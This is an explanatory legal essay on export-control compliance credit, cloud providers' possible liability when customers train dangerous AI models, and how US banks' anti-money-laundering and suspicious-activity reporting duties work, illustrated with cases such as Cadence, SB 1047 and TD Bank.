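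Cadence's compliance review had uncovered the customer about five months before the subpoena arrived. Under today's guidelines, reporting the 56 exports in that time would have halved BIS's maximum penalty for an egregious case, from $90.6 million to $45.3 million. Reporting them might not have prevented prosecution, given how sensitive the university was and how many managers had dealt with it. But because Cadence dropped the customer without telling the government, it benefited far less from its compliance program than it could have.

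### Two settlements in 2026

In February 2026 Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. BIS announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer worked there. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) reports that the company must also audit its compliance program twice and certify the results. A compliance program can hardly be a mitigating factor when BIS holds some of its staff responsible for the violation.

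BIS treated Coastal, a smaller equipment maker, differently. It alleged that Coastal lacked formal compliance procedures or did not know that its sales to two companies in the Chinese SMIC group needed licenses. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) describes a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended for a year because Coastal had shown that it could not afford much. Coastal must train its compliance staff within six months and give BIS an internal audit within nine. Because the suspension depended on Coastal's finances, it does not show that having no program is cheaper. The settlement does show that BIS uses small cases partly to make companies build the compliance programs they should have had.

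### Why credit is not a defense

A compliance program can reduce the penalty for a violation, but it is not a defense to the charge. If the server maker needed a license to sell the racks to the Malaysian operator and did not have one, it broke the law, however good its checks were. Under the BIS guidelines, companies also have no right to a settlement or to particular terms.

Cadence had a procedure for cutting off customers that BIS added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let three of them, including Huawei, keep downloading software. Most of the downloads were useless because the procedure had stopped Cadence from issuing the keys that unlock them. BIS still charged the downloads as prohibited exports, in three of its 61 civil charges against the company, without alleging that anyone knew about them.

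American criminal law can hold a company liable for an employee's act that the company had forbidden. In 1972 the Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction for taking part in an illegal boycott, even though the purchasing agent responsible had been told not to. Under British bribery law, by contrast, a company that fails to prevent a bribe has a complete defense if it can prove that it had adequate anti-bribery procedures.

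An American vendor can still use its compliance program's records as evidence that it did not know about a violation, but only against charges that require knowledge, and only if the records convince someone who already knows the violation happened.

### The safe harbor that BIS proposed in 2004

A BIS proposal of October 2004 would have given exporters something closer to a defense, but it would also have made knowledge easier to prove in civil cases. A company would have "known" a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not true. The present definition requires the company itself to be aware of a high probability that the fact is true.

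The other half was a safe harbor from this wider liability. To qualify, an exporter had to:

1. meet every license requirement that depended on the item or its destination;
2. check the parties against the government's lists;
3. look for red flags, whose official number would have grown from 12 to 23, and resolve any it found;
4. send BIS a full report on the red flags and how it had resolved them before shipping.

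BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If it agreed that the red flags were resolved, or told the exporter it would not respond, the exporter could ship without the risk that BIS would later treat it as having known because a reasonable person would have. The protection did not cover an exporter that actually knew something was wrong or believed it more likely than not. The exporter could not apply for a license for the same deal while BIS was considering its report.

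BIS argued, unconvincingly, that the new definition changed little, because careful companies already stopped a sale once trouble seemed more likely than not. An exporter that sees a 55 percent chance of diversion may not consider that probability "high", and one that honestly misjudges the facts may see no danger. Under the proposal, both would have had knowledge if a reasonable person in their position would have thought diversion more likely than not.

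The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* lists Boeing, Sun Microsystems and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the commenters. BIS summarized the objections when it withdrew the proposal in the Federal Register (2006). Commenters most often complained that the new definition was a change presented as a clarification, and that BIS had given no reason for it. Several predicted that few companies would use the safe harbor because it was too long and complicated. Some thought applying for a license would be simpler and probably faster. BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify exporters' duties nor make the rules more effective. Export Law Blog's *BIS Admits That Safe Harbor Was a Shipwreck* (2006) reported the withdrawal the same day.

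The exporters had good reason to refuse, because accepting would have held them to a standard close to negligence on every sale in return for protection they had to request one sale at a time. A 45-day wait would be unreasonable for a company that ships thousands of inexpensive parts a week.

The bargain would suit AI chips better. A server maker with an order for 250 servers from an unknown reseller in Manila has a few weeks to spare, a lot of money at stake and a short list of red flags. It might gladly send BIS the power contract and the ownership records if it could then ship without worrying about how those documents would look in two years. BIS would need enough staff to answer on time and would have to accept some of the blame if it approved a smuggler.

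### Do good programs create the knowledge that convicts?

A company's checks produce emails, reports and training records, which prosecutors can use to show what the company knew. Cadence's case seems to confirm that these records can hurt a company. Prosecutors cited the export control officer's email about the listing, and the training on red flags, as evidence of knowledge. The 2020 review made the later transfer to Phytium much harder to excuse. A company with no officer and no review would have left fewer such records. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described the general problem in 1994. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it looks for them, looking can raise its expected punishment, so it may choose to look less.

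The Cadence evidence supports this argument less than it first appears to. Most of the damaging messages came from salespeople, technicians and finance staff who would have written them even without a compliance program. The Entity List was public, and the equipment was on a military campus. If Cadence had done its 2020 review in 2015, it could have prevented nearly all of the 56 exports. The program hurt Cadence mainly because it found the problem five years late, and managers then went ahead with the Phytium deal.

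Ignorance also gives little protection where liability is strict, as it is for sales of AI chips to Chinese-owned buyers.

Whether a company gains by reporting what it finds is a closer question. Suppose the server maker's annual review discovers its clerk's $10 million mistake. If it reports the sale, BIS's starting amount is at most $5 million. If it hides the sale and BIS finds out, the concealment could push the penalty towards the $20 million maximum. Comparing these two ceilings, reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above

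5 ÷ 20 = 25 percent

BIS often treats an honest, isolated mistake more leniently than the maximum penalty suggests. If the company expects to pay $1 million after reporting, the break-even chance of being caught falls to 5 percent. General Prohibition Ten is another reason to report, because it now bars the server maker from repairing the racks.

The argument that the law discourages asking questions is strongest for cloud providers. A provider that asks nothing and sees nothing suspicious has no liability under § 744.24, so it has no penalty for a compliance program to reduce. A competitor that collects ownership charts may misread one and later have to explain why it didn't understand its own files. Customers who want hundreds of advanced chips usually leave clues, so complete ignorance is hard to maintain. Still, a discount on penalties cannot correct the incentive to avoid asking. The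 government would have to require all providers to ask, or protect those that do, as it protects banks that report their suspicions.

### Does credit reward paperwork?

Policies, training videos and certificates cost a company much less than turning away a large customer, so if officials give credit for documents, vendors will produce them. The Cadence case again offers some support for this, since its staff had attended the training and the company had asked both CSCC and Phytium for written assurances.

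BIS's guidelines consider whether a compliance program is adequate as well as whether one exists, and prosecutors are supposed to ask whether it works in practice. The prosecutors who dealt with Cadence gave the company credit for what it did from 2020 onwards, but none for the training it had run before then.

But the program that earned the credit was new, which weakens this reply. The agreement describes it as effective, although neither side could yet know how it would perform when a red flag involved a valuable customer. Older programs are also hard to judge, because officials see them mostly after they have failed.

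Officials can look at evidence that is expensive for the company to produce. They could ask how many orders the compliance staff stopped last year, how large those orders were, and whether a sales manager overruled any of the decisions. They can also look at how employees are paid. In 2020, commissions potentially attributable to one customer, CSCC, made up almost half of one Cadence employee's income, so training was unlikely to make that employee report CSCC. A vendor could hold back commissions on large orders until the compliance staff have confirmed the buyer's ownership and visited the site.

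A vendor could also test its staff by having an outside firm place a fake order from a new company, with a payer in Hong Kong and a data center that has too little power. The vendor would count how many salespeople referred the order to the compliance staff. If most of them sent a quote instead, managers would have to fix the problem quickly, because there would now be a record that they knew their checks did not work.

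## Liability when a customer trains a dangerous model

Export-control compliance programs screen for foreign owners and forbidden destinations. They would not flag an American-owned startup in Ohio that rents 2,000 B200 chips from an American cloud provider for six months to train a protein-design model. The startup sells copies of the model, and one buyer uses his copy to make a toxin that kills forty people. The buyer has no money and the startup goes bankrupt, so the victims' families sue the cloud provider, which earned about $26 million from the rental at $3 per chip per hour.

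Export rules don't cover a purely domestic rental like this one, so the families need either a statutory duty that the provider failed to meet or a claim under tort law.

### The clause that California almost passed

No American statute generally requires a cloud provider to ask what a domestic customer is training. California came closest with a 2024 bill that was mainly about developers, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*. One section dealt with anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning networked machines that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. On B200s, counting 16-bit calculations, that is

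10²⁰ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 44,000 chips

The clause applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have had to:

- collect the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat both steps before each further use on that scale;
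- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was training or running.

A first violation would have cost an operator at most $50,000. The bill did not specify what an operator should do if a customer confirmed that it was training a covered model, and did not require the operator to refuse the customer or tell anyone. The clause would have produced records and a means of shutdown, but left others to decide whether to use them.

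Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The Ohio startup is an example. Its chips could have performed at most

2,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

which is below the bill's threshold, so the provider would probably have owed nothing under SB 1047 either.

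The laws that legislators did pass bind developers:

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Effect on compute vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Much the same developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
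| EU AI Act (2024) | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations | Document the compute used; for the largest models, also test for serious risks, report incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Indirect, through the developer's contracts |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the clause on private ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have duties under these laws for the models they develop themselves, but not for what their customers train. The European law comes closest to imposing duties on vendors. A developer that must secure the machines holding its model will ask its cloud provider for guarantees, and companies that supply tools or services for "high-risk" AI systems must give the system's maker the information it needs. However, this rule only requires vendors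 to inform their customers, not to investigate them.

American criminal law forbids some kinds of help. For example, the federal biological weapons statute punishes anyone who knowingly helps an organization develop a biological weapon. A provider that never learned its customer was developing a toxin did not violate that statute.

### Aiding and abetting

The families could accuse the provider of helping the killer. The leading modern decision on when a service provider has "aided and abetted" its customers is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to remove the group.

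The justices ruled unanimously for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting means taking a "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" part in someone else's wrong. Courts weigh how much the defendant knew together with how much it helped, and weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other. The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and there was no sign that the gunman had used their platforms to plan the attack. The Supreme Court also noted that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they used a service for illegal purposes.

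That last point would be a cloud provider's first defense if it were sued over a tenant, but the defense would be weaker than Twitter's because the facts differ. Twitter's users opened free accounts without speaking to anyone, whereas a customer that rents 2,000 chips usually negotiates a contract and may get help from the provider's engineers. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* notes that the justices left room for liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group is enough to make the company liable. Chips that mostly run chatbots and weather models don't seem to belong in the second category.

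*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the chip trade, because it involved manufacturers, distributors and dealers. Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. For reasons particular to gun law, it applied the criminal test for aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant take part in the crime wanting it to happen. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors rather than to the dealers, Mexico had not named the bad dealers, and the manufacturers offered everyone the same terms. The Court treated their failure to police the distribution chain as only an omission.

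Justice Elena Kagan's opinion contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying about 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts for his biggest orders and pressed him to buy more, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Court upheld the conviction because the pharmacy had actively encouraged the purchases despite the warning.

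Lower courts have since had to distinguish between the two. In the D.C. Circuit's *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (2026), victims of attacks in Iraq sued drug and medical equipment companies that had sold to the Iraqi health ministry while a militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, controlled it. The companies allegedly paid bribes of about 20 percent on each contract and shipped extra drugs for free, which the militia resold to finance attacks. The court let the case go ahead. It held that a defendant must know its help will be used for further attacks or make them materially more likely, not merely that the help goes to a terrorist group. Plaintiffs need not show that the defendant wanted the attacks to happen, or trace specific funds to specific bombs. AstraZeneca (2026) and the other companies asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision.

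The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on how unusual the dealings were, and a later ruling shows how much that matters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed claims against two operators of cryptocurrency platforms that Hamas had used, concluding that defects in the platforms' compliance programs did not make the operators responsible for the attacks of October 7, 2023. A cloud provider with lax customer checks and a customer that did serious harm would cite this decision, since lax checks affect every customer alike.

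These cases interpret federal statutes, and the Ohio families would probably sue under state law, where judges may follow the same reasoning but don't have to. Ohio law is unfavorable to them because the state's supreme court declined in 2012, in a dairy dispute, to recognize a general civil claim for assisting another person's wrong. The families would also struggle to show that the provider "consciously" joined in a wrong if the startup, its customer, was only careless about its buyers.

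Foreign victims lost another legal route on June 23, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that neither the Alien Tort Statute nor the Torture Victim Protection Act lets private plaintiffs sue over aiding and abetting (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*). Members of the Falun Gong movement had accused Cisco of building customized software that Chinese authorities used to find and torture them (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*). The ruling limits who may sue, but does not hold that customizing a product for a torturer is lawful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, stresses that Commerce Department rules permitted the sales. The appeals court had still been ready to send Cisco to trial, so complying with export law may not protect a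 vendor from every other claim.

### Cox, and the warning that did not matter

Cox Communications, an internet provider, knew far more about its customers' wrongdoing than Twitter did. Copyright owners had sent it over 160,000 notices about subscribers who downloaded music illegally, according to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox kept many of those subscribers connected, and a jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

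In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the finding that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve a particular subscriber it knows will infringe is not enough.

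This nearly settles whether a cloud provider is liable for a tenant's copyright infringement. If a publisher tells the provider that a tenant is training on pirated books, and the provider does nothing, the provider is not liable for contributing to the infringement. The publisher might instead claim vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped. Cox avoided vicarious liability on appeal because it charged subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did. The publisher would have a slightly better argument against a cloud provider, which bills by the chip-hour and so earns more the longer the tenant trains.

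*Cox* is only an analogy in the toxin case. The justices were reluctant to expand liability that Congress had not written into the Copyright Act, but for centuries courts have held people responsible, even without a statute, for careless conduct that kills others. The decision is more instructive about safe harbors. Congress had promised internet providers protection if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, thought providers now had little reason to do so because they faced hardly any liability anyway. Similarly, few cloud providers would go to the trouble of qualifying for a safe harbor that required them to check their tenants unless they faced a real threat of liability.

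### Negligence

To win in negligence, the families must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the deaths. Duty is the hard part, because American law does not usually require anyone to control other people or protect strangers from them. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court declined to find that gun makers owed shooting victims a duty of care in marketing their guns, because the possible victims were too numerous and too many steps separated them from the makers.

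One exception is negligent entrustment. A person who gives something to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for the injuries that follow. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that American judges often follow, describes this as a rule about supplying objects, so it fits a company that sells racks better than one that rents out time on them. A companion rule in the Restatement applies to an owner who keeps control of a thing but lets someone use it when he knows, or should know, that the user is likely to endanger others. This rule fits a data center quite well. The provider can cut off a tenant, which a chip seller cannot do, and that power is the best reason to hold the provider responsible.

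"Should know" is much broader than anything in the aiding-and-abetting cases because it covers simple carelessness. *Smith & Wesson* does not narrow it. Most of Mexico's claims were for negligence, but a federal statute blocks nearly all such claims against gun makers, and the Supreme Court did not rule on their merits. Cloud providers have no such statute. A provider that hosted the finished model might invoke Section 230, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content, but that defense fits poorly with a complaint about renting out chips.

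### Three versions of the Ohio case

If nobody warned the provider, it almost certainly wins, because it cannot have joined in a wrong it didn't know about. The families would argue that anybody renting out 2,000 chips should ask what they are for. The provider can reply that most of its competitors don't ask either, but that defense has limits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. Careful screening by the largest cloud companies could therefore raise the standard for the rest. But even if the provider had asked, the startup would have answered truthfully that it designed proteins for medicine, and the provider would still have signed the contract.

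Now suppose someone sends the provider's abuse desk an anonymous email in the third month: "These people don't care who gets hurt." This is still nowhere near aiding and abetting. For negligence it matters a little, because it makes a question reasonable. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a precaution is due when it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If the email suggests a 1 in 10,000 chance of forty deaths, and each life counts for $13 million, roughly the figure American transport regulators use, the expected harm is

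40 × $13 million ÷ 10,000 = $52,000

A few hours of an employee's time cost far less than that, so the provider should call the startup and look at what it sells. Ending a $26 million contract would cost far more, so the provider need not end it on this evidence. Judges rarely do the arithmetic, but they reason in much the same way. A provider that ignored the email was arguably careless, but the families would still have to prove that a call would have uncovered something.

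In the last version, the startup's former head of safety writes to the provider's legal department. She encloses test results showing that the model helps with the toxin. She names a buyer who has written online that he wants to poison people, and says he will download the model from the provider's servers in eleven days. She asks the provider to suspend the startup's account. An account manager forwards the letter with a note that the contract is up for renewal, and nobody replies.

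The families now have a strong negligence claim. *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) is an unusually close parallel. A Missouri mother called a gun shop, named her daughter, said she was severely mentally ill and begged the shop not to sell her a gun. Two days later the shop sold her one, and within about an hour she had killed her father. The state's supreme court allowed a claim for negligent entrustment, and the shop settled for $2.2 million. The provider could argue that the startup, unlike the daughter, was not the killer, but this argument is weak because the letter named the buyer. The provider has a better defense on causation, because if the buyer had already downloaded the model file when the letter arrived, switching off the chips would have saved no one.

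Aiding-and-abetting liability remains uncertain even here. The provider treated the startup like any other tenant, which resembles *Smith & Wesson*, although the letter supplied names and Mexico never did. If the provider had answered the letter by offering the startup a renewal discount and moving its account to a server the safety staff did not monitor, the case would look like *Direct Sales*. An executive who left the letter unopened because he had guessed its contents would probably fare no better, at least if the court borrowed the willful blindness test from *Global-Tech*.

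### Should a statute require vendors to check?

Tort law makes a provider liable only after people have died, and only if someone had sent it a clear written warning. Damages are also a weak deterrent when the harm is enormous. A startup with $50 million has no more to lose from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $50 million one, and beyond some point this is true of cloud companies too. Supporters of a statutory duty want a rule that applies earlier. A very large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, and few companies can rent those out, so a legislature would have to regulate perhaps a few dozen firms rather than every programmer.

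The provider also holds evidence that nobody else has. If the startup's founders destroyed their records, the provider would still know which addresses had connected to the cluster, on what dates, and how many chips were running. This is the best argument for SB 1047's seven-year record-keeping rule, and it doesn't depend on the provider guessing correctly what a tenant is doing. It is a much weaker argument for making the provider assess intentions, since the provider can learn almost nothing about what a model can do from a bill and a power reading.

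The opponents' most serious difficulty is that nobody agrees on what a dangerous training run is. The number of operations is easy to measure and ages badly. Suppose B200s run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 31 million chip-hours, and at $3 an hour it costs

31 million × $3 = $93 million

That is below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so two years after the veto, the bill would not have covered a model trained at its compute threshold. Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal on foreign training runs combined a numerical threshold with a judgment about whether the model could help hackers, which a cloud provider has no good way to make. A lower threshold would cover the Ohio startup, but also many harmless companies.

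Both industry and civil liberties groups objected on privacy grounds. The trade association CCIA (2024) complained that operators would have to collect personal data and predict customers' intentions, and that developers would have to install a "kill switch". The digital rights group EFF (2024) worried that the bill left unclear how officials could demand records or a shutdown, which might let the government control models it disliked. CCIA's complaint seems overstated for clusters of 44,000 chips, whose customers are companies with lawyers, and the final bill let them give corporate contact details instead of a person's. EFF's concern is stronger, because an official with a grudge could misuse a shutdown mechanism meant for emergencies. The bill should have said who could order a shutdown and how the customer could appeal.

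Customers can also avoid checks by renting elsewhere. If only California had required checks, a developer could have rented in Ohio, and if only the United States had, it could have rented in Norway. This objection is weakest for the customers SB 1047 was aimed at, because few places have the chips and power for a very large run, which makes moving one slow and expensive. It is stronger for a run the size of the startup's. Many of the largest developers own their clusters, so they have no vendor to check them.

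A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. A legislature could require providers to assign someone to read specific warnings about a tenant, to investigate those warnings within a few days, and to record what they decided. Such a law would not have to define a dangerous model, and providers would not have to monitor customers nobody had complained about. The law would invite false warnings from competitors and disgruntled employees, so providers would need to be free to dismiss warnings they found baseless. Federal law already takes a similar approach to child sexual abuse material, which cloud companies must report when they learn of it but don't have to search for.

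The provider would also need legal permission to pass on a warning. Under the Stored Communications Act, a company that sells computing services to the public generally may not volunteer a customer's records to the government. Exceptions include emergencies that threaten death or serious injury and cases where the customer has consented. The letter about the toxin would probably qualify as an emergency. An odd training run with no named buyer probably would not, and a careful lawyer might advise the provider not to report it. The Cloud Security Act, the June 2026 bill that would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce, would presumably remove that doubt, but only for reports to that department.

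## How banks are made to know their customers

Unlike most cloud providers, American banks are allowed to report their customers to the government, and the law requires them to do so. Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks keep records of their customers' dealings and send some of those records to the government. The Treasury Department runs the system through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Lawyers call the field anti-money-laundering (AML), because its main aim is to stop criminals from making their income look legitimate.

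At first, banks only had to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress has never raised that threshold, although $10,000 in 1970 would be worth more than $80,000 today. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes the later growth of banks' duties as a "largely one-way ratchet". Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986 as part of the war on drugs, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it required customer checks that banks had resisted for years.

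### Opening an account

Suppose Peter Holm walks into a bank in New Jersey and asks to open an account for Holm Kitchen Supply, which he says sells pans to restaurants. Even if nothing about him is suspicious, the bank must take the company's name, address and taxpayer number and check that the company exists, for example by looking at its incorporation papers.

The bank must then identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning everyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who runs it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains that the bank collects each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or a permitted substitute, and verifies their identity. Holm and his sister each own 40 percent of the company and a friend owns the other 20 percent, so the bank does not have to learn the friend's name.

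The bank confirms that Holm and his sister are real people, but it may generally take Holm's word that they own the company unless it has reason to doubt him. A criminal who can persuade an honest relative to sign the form therefore has a good chance of passing the check.

Next, the bank works out what to expect from the account and how risky it is. Holm says he will take in about $60,000 a month, mostly in checks and card payments from restaurants. The bank rates him a low risk. A jewelry exporter or a money-transfer company would get a higher rating, more questions and more frequent reviews. The bank can later compare what Holm does with what he said he would do.

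### From an alert to a report

For four months the account looks normal. In the fifth, Holm makes ten cash deposits of about $9,600 each, on different days and at different branches, and wires the money to an electronics exporter in Hong Kong, usually the next morning.

The bank must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a single day, but Holm's never do. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, and the bank's software checks for it. The software raises an alert, and an investigator opens the file.

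Most alerts do not lead to a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

The investigator asks Holm about the cash. He says he has been selling at street fairs, but he has no receipts and can't explain why a pan wholesaler is paying for electronics. The bank must now file a suspicious activity report. The test, which FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) sets out, covers transactions of at least $5,000 in total that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" fall into one of three groups:

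- they involve money from crime;
- they are designed to evade the reporting rules;
- they have no apparent lawful purpose, or are unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The investigator writes down the dates, amounts, branches and the name of the company in Hong Kong. The bank doesn't need to know whether Holm has committed a crime, or which one. It generally has 30 days after detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

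### What the bank may tell Holm

Nobody at the bank may tell Holm about the report. FinCEN and four banking regulators explain in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that a warning could alert a suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the employee who filed the report.

The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the facts behind it. The bank may ask Holm where the cash came from, discuss particular deposits with him, and tell him that it is closing his account over suspected fraud. A customer who knows the rules could guess that the bank had filed a report, and FinCEN accepts this. Banks had complained that they did not know how much they could say, and that uncertainty left some customers without an explanation when their accounts were closed.

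If Holm turns out to be innocent, he will have a hard time suing the bank. The safe harbor in the U.S. Code's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority* protects a bank and its employees from liability for reporting a possible crime and for not telling the customer. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the bank must have suspected the customer in good faith. One in Atlanta thought so in 1997, but one in New York rejected that condition in 1999.

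The safe harbor protects the bank only against claims over the report. Prosecutors can still charge a bank that knowingly launders money, even if it files reports about it. A report also does not freeze the money. The bank may close Holm's account or keep it open, and the police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it. If the deposits continue, the bank can report them again after each 90-day period.

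### What FinCEN and the police do with it

The report goes into a database, where it may sit for years before anyone reads it. According to FinCEN, 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database. Suppose a detective in Ohio investigating fentanyl sales finds Holm's name in a dealer's phone. She searches the database for it, finds the report and learns which bank to ask for records. She uses the report as a lead and subpoenas the bank's records to use as evidence.

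She can do this without a search warrant because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records about them.

FinCEN can also ask banks whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent nearly 14,000 financial institutions 1,065 such requests from the police, covering 6,883 people and companies. The institutions reported 64,259 matches, or about nine for each name. This lets the detective quickly find out that Holm has accounts at four other banks. Banks may also share information with one another if they register, and about 7,200 institutions have.

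### A duty that comes before suspicion

The bank noticed Holm because it had built a system to notice people like him. Every bank must have an AML program with five elements, which bankers call pillars:

1. internal policies and controls, including a way to monitor transactions;
2. independent testing of the program;
3. a named officer who is responsible for it;
4. training for staff;
5. continuing checks on customers, based on risk.

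Government examiners regularly visit the bank to check whether the program works. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and other agencies examine the rest. Examiners read the bank's procedures, pull a sample of alerts and ask why staff dismissed them. Judge and Kashyap think these visits matter a good deal. Money-transfer companies have many of the same legal duties, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supervises them much less effectively, and their compliance seems to be worse.

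This kind of duty differs from willful blindness, which requires a defendant who already suspects something. If Holm's bank had bought no monitoring software, nobody there would have suspected him, so nobody could have been willfully blind to him. But the bank would still have broken the Bank Secrecy Act by running without an adequate program, even if all its customers were honest. The government doesn't have to prove that any criminal money passed through the bank.

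The bank's state of mind still matters, but the question is what it thought about its program rather than about Holm. For the main civil penalties, the government must show that the bank acted willfully, which in this part of the law includes reckless disregard and willful blindness. There are also small penalties for simple negligence. In a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the bank knew its conduct was unlawful, which is easier when examiners have been writing to the bank about its program for years.

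### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024, to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money. It was the first American bank to plead guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy.

TD Bank's anti-money-laundering program had an officer, written policies and investigators, and it looked adequate on paper. But according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which required that budgets not increase from year to year even as the bank and its risks grew. From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software, although its regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns. It deliberately left most checks and domestic electronic transfers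 out of automatic monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

Nearly all of that money was presumably legitimate, such as wages and rent. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report at about $1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of one percent of the unmonitored sum. A bank has to look at a vast number of ordinary payments to find the few suspicious ones, so an executive who cuts the monitoring budget will see no harm for years.

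Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. One processed over $470 million, largely in cash, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. A second moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts linked to a jewelry business before the bank reported it. The third deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, and five bank employees helped by issuing dozens of cards.

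Employees had noticed some of this and joked in internal messages that the bank was convenient for criminals. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit told managers that it was short more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended waiting to see whether it really needed them. The same person later became the officer responsible for the whole program and listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment in self-assessments. More than $5 billion passed through the accounts of customers whom the bank had decided to drop but kept on a waiting list.

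Prosecutors calculated the fine without reference to the sums laundered. The Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* explains that a bank can owe up to $500,000 for each day it lacks a working AML program, and that prosecutors had never sought this maximum before. They counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023:

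3,591 days × $500,000 ≈ $1.8 billion

A 20 percent reduction for partial cooperation and remediation brings this to about $1.44 billion, close to the actual fine of $1.43 billion. The bank also forfeited $452 million, and FinCEN added a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. After the agencies credited some payments to one another, the total was about $3 billion. TD Bank also accepted outside monitors and a cap on its American assets. Investors probably took more notice of the cap, because it stops the bank from growing, no matter how much it is willing to pay.

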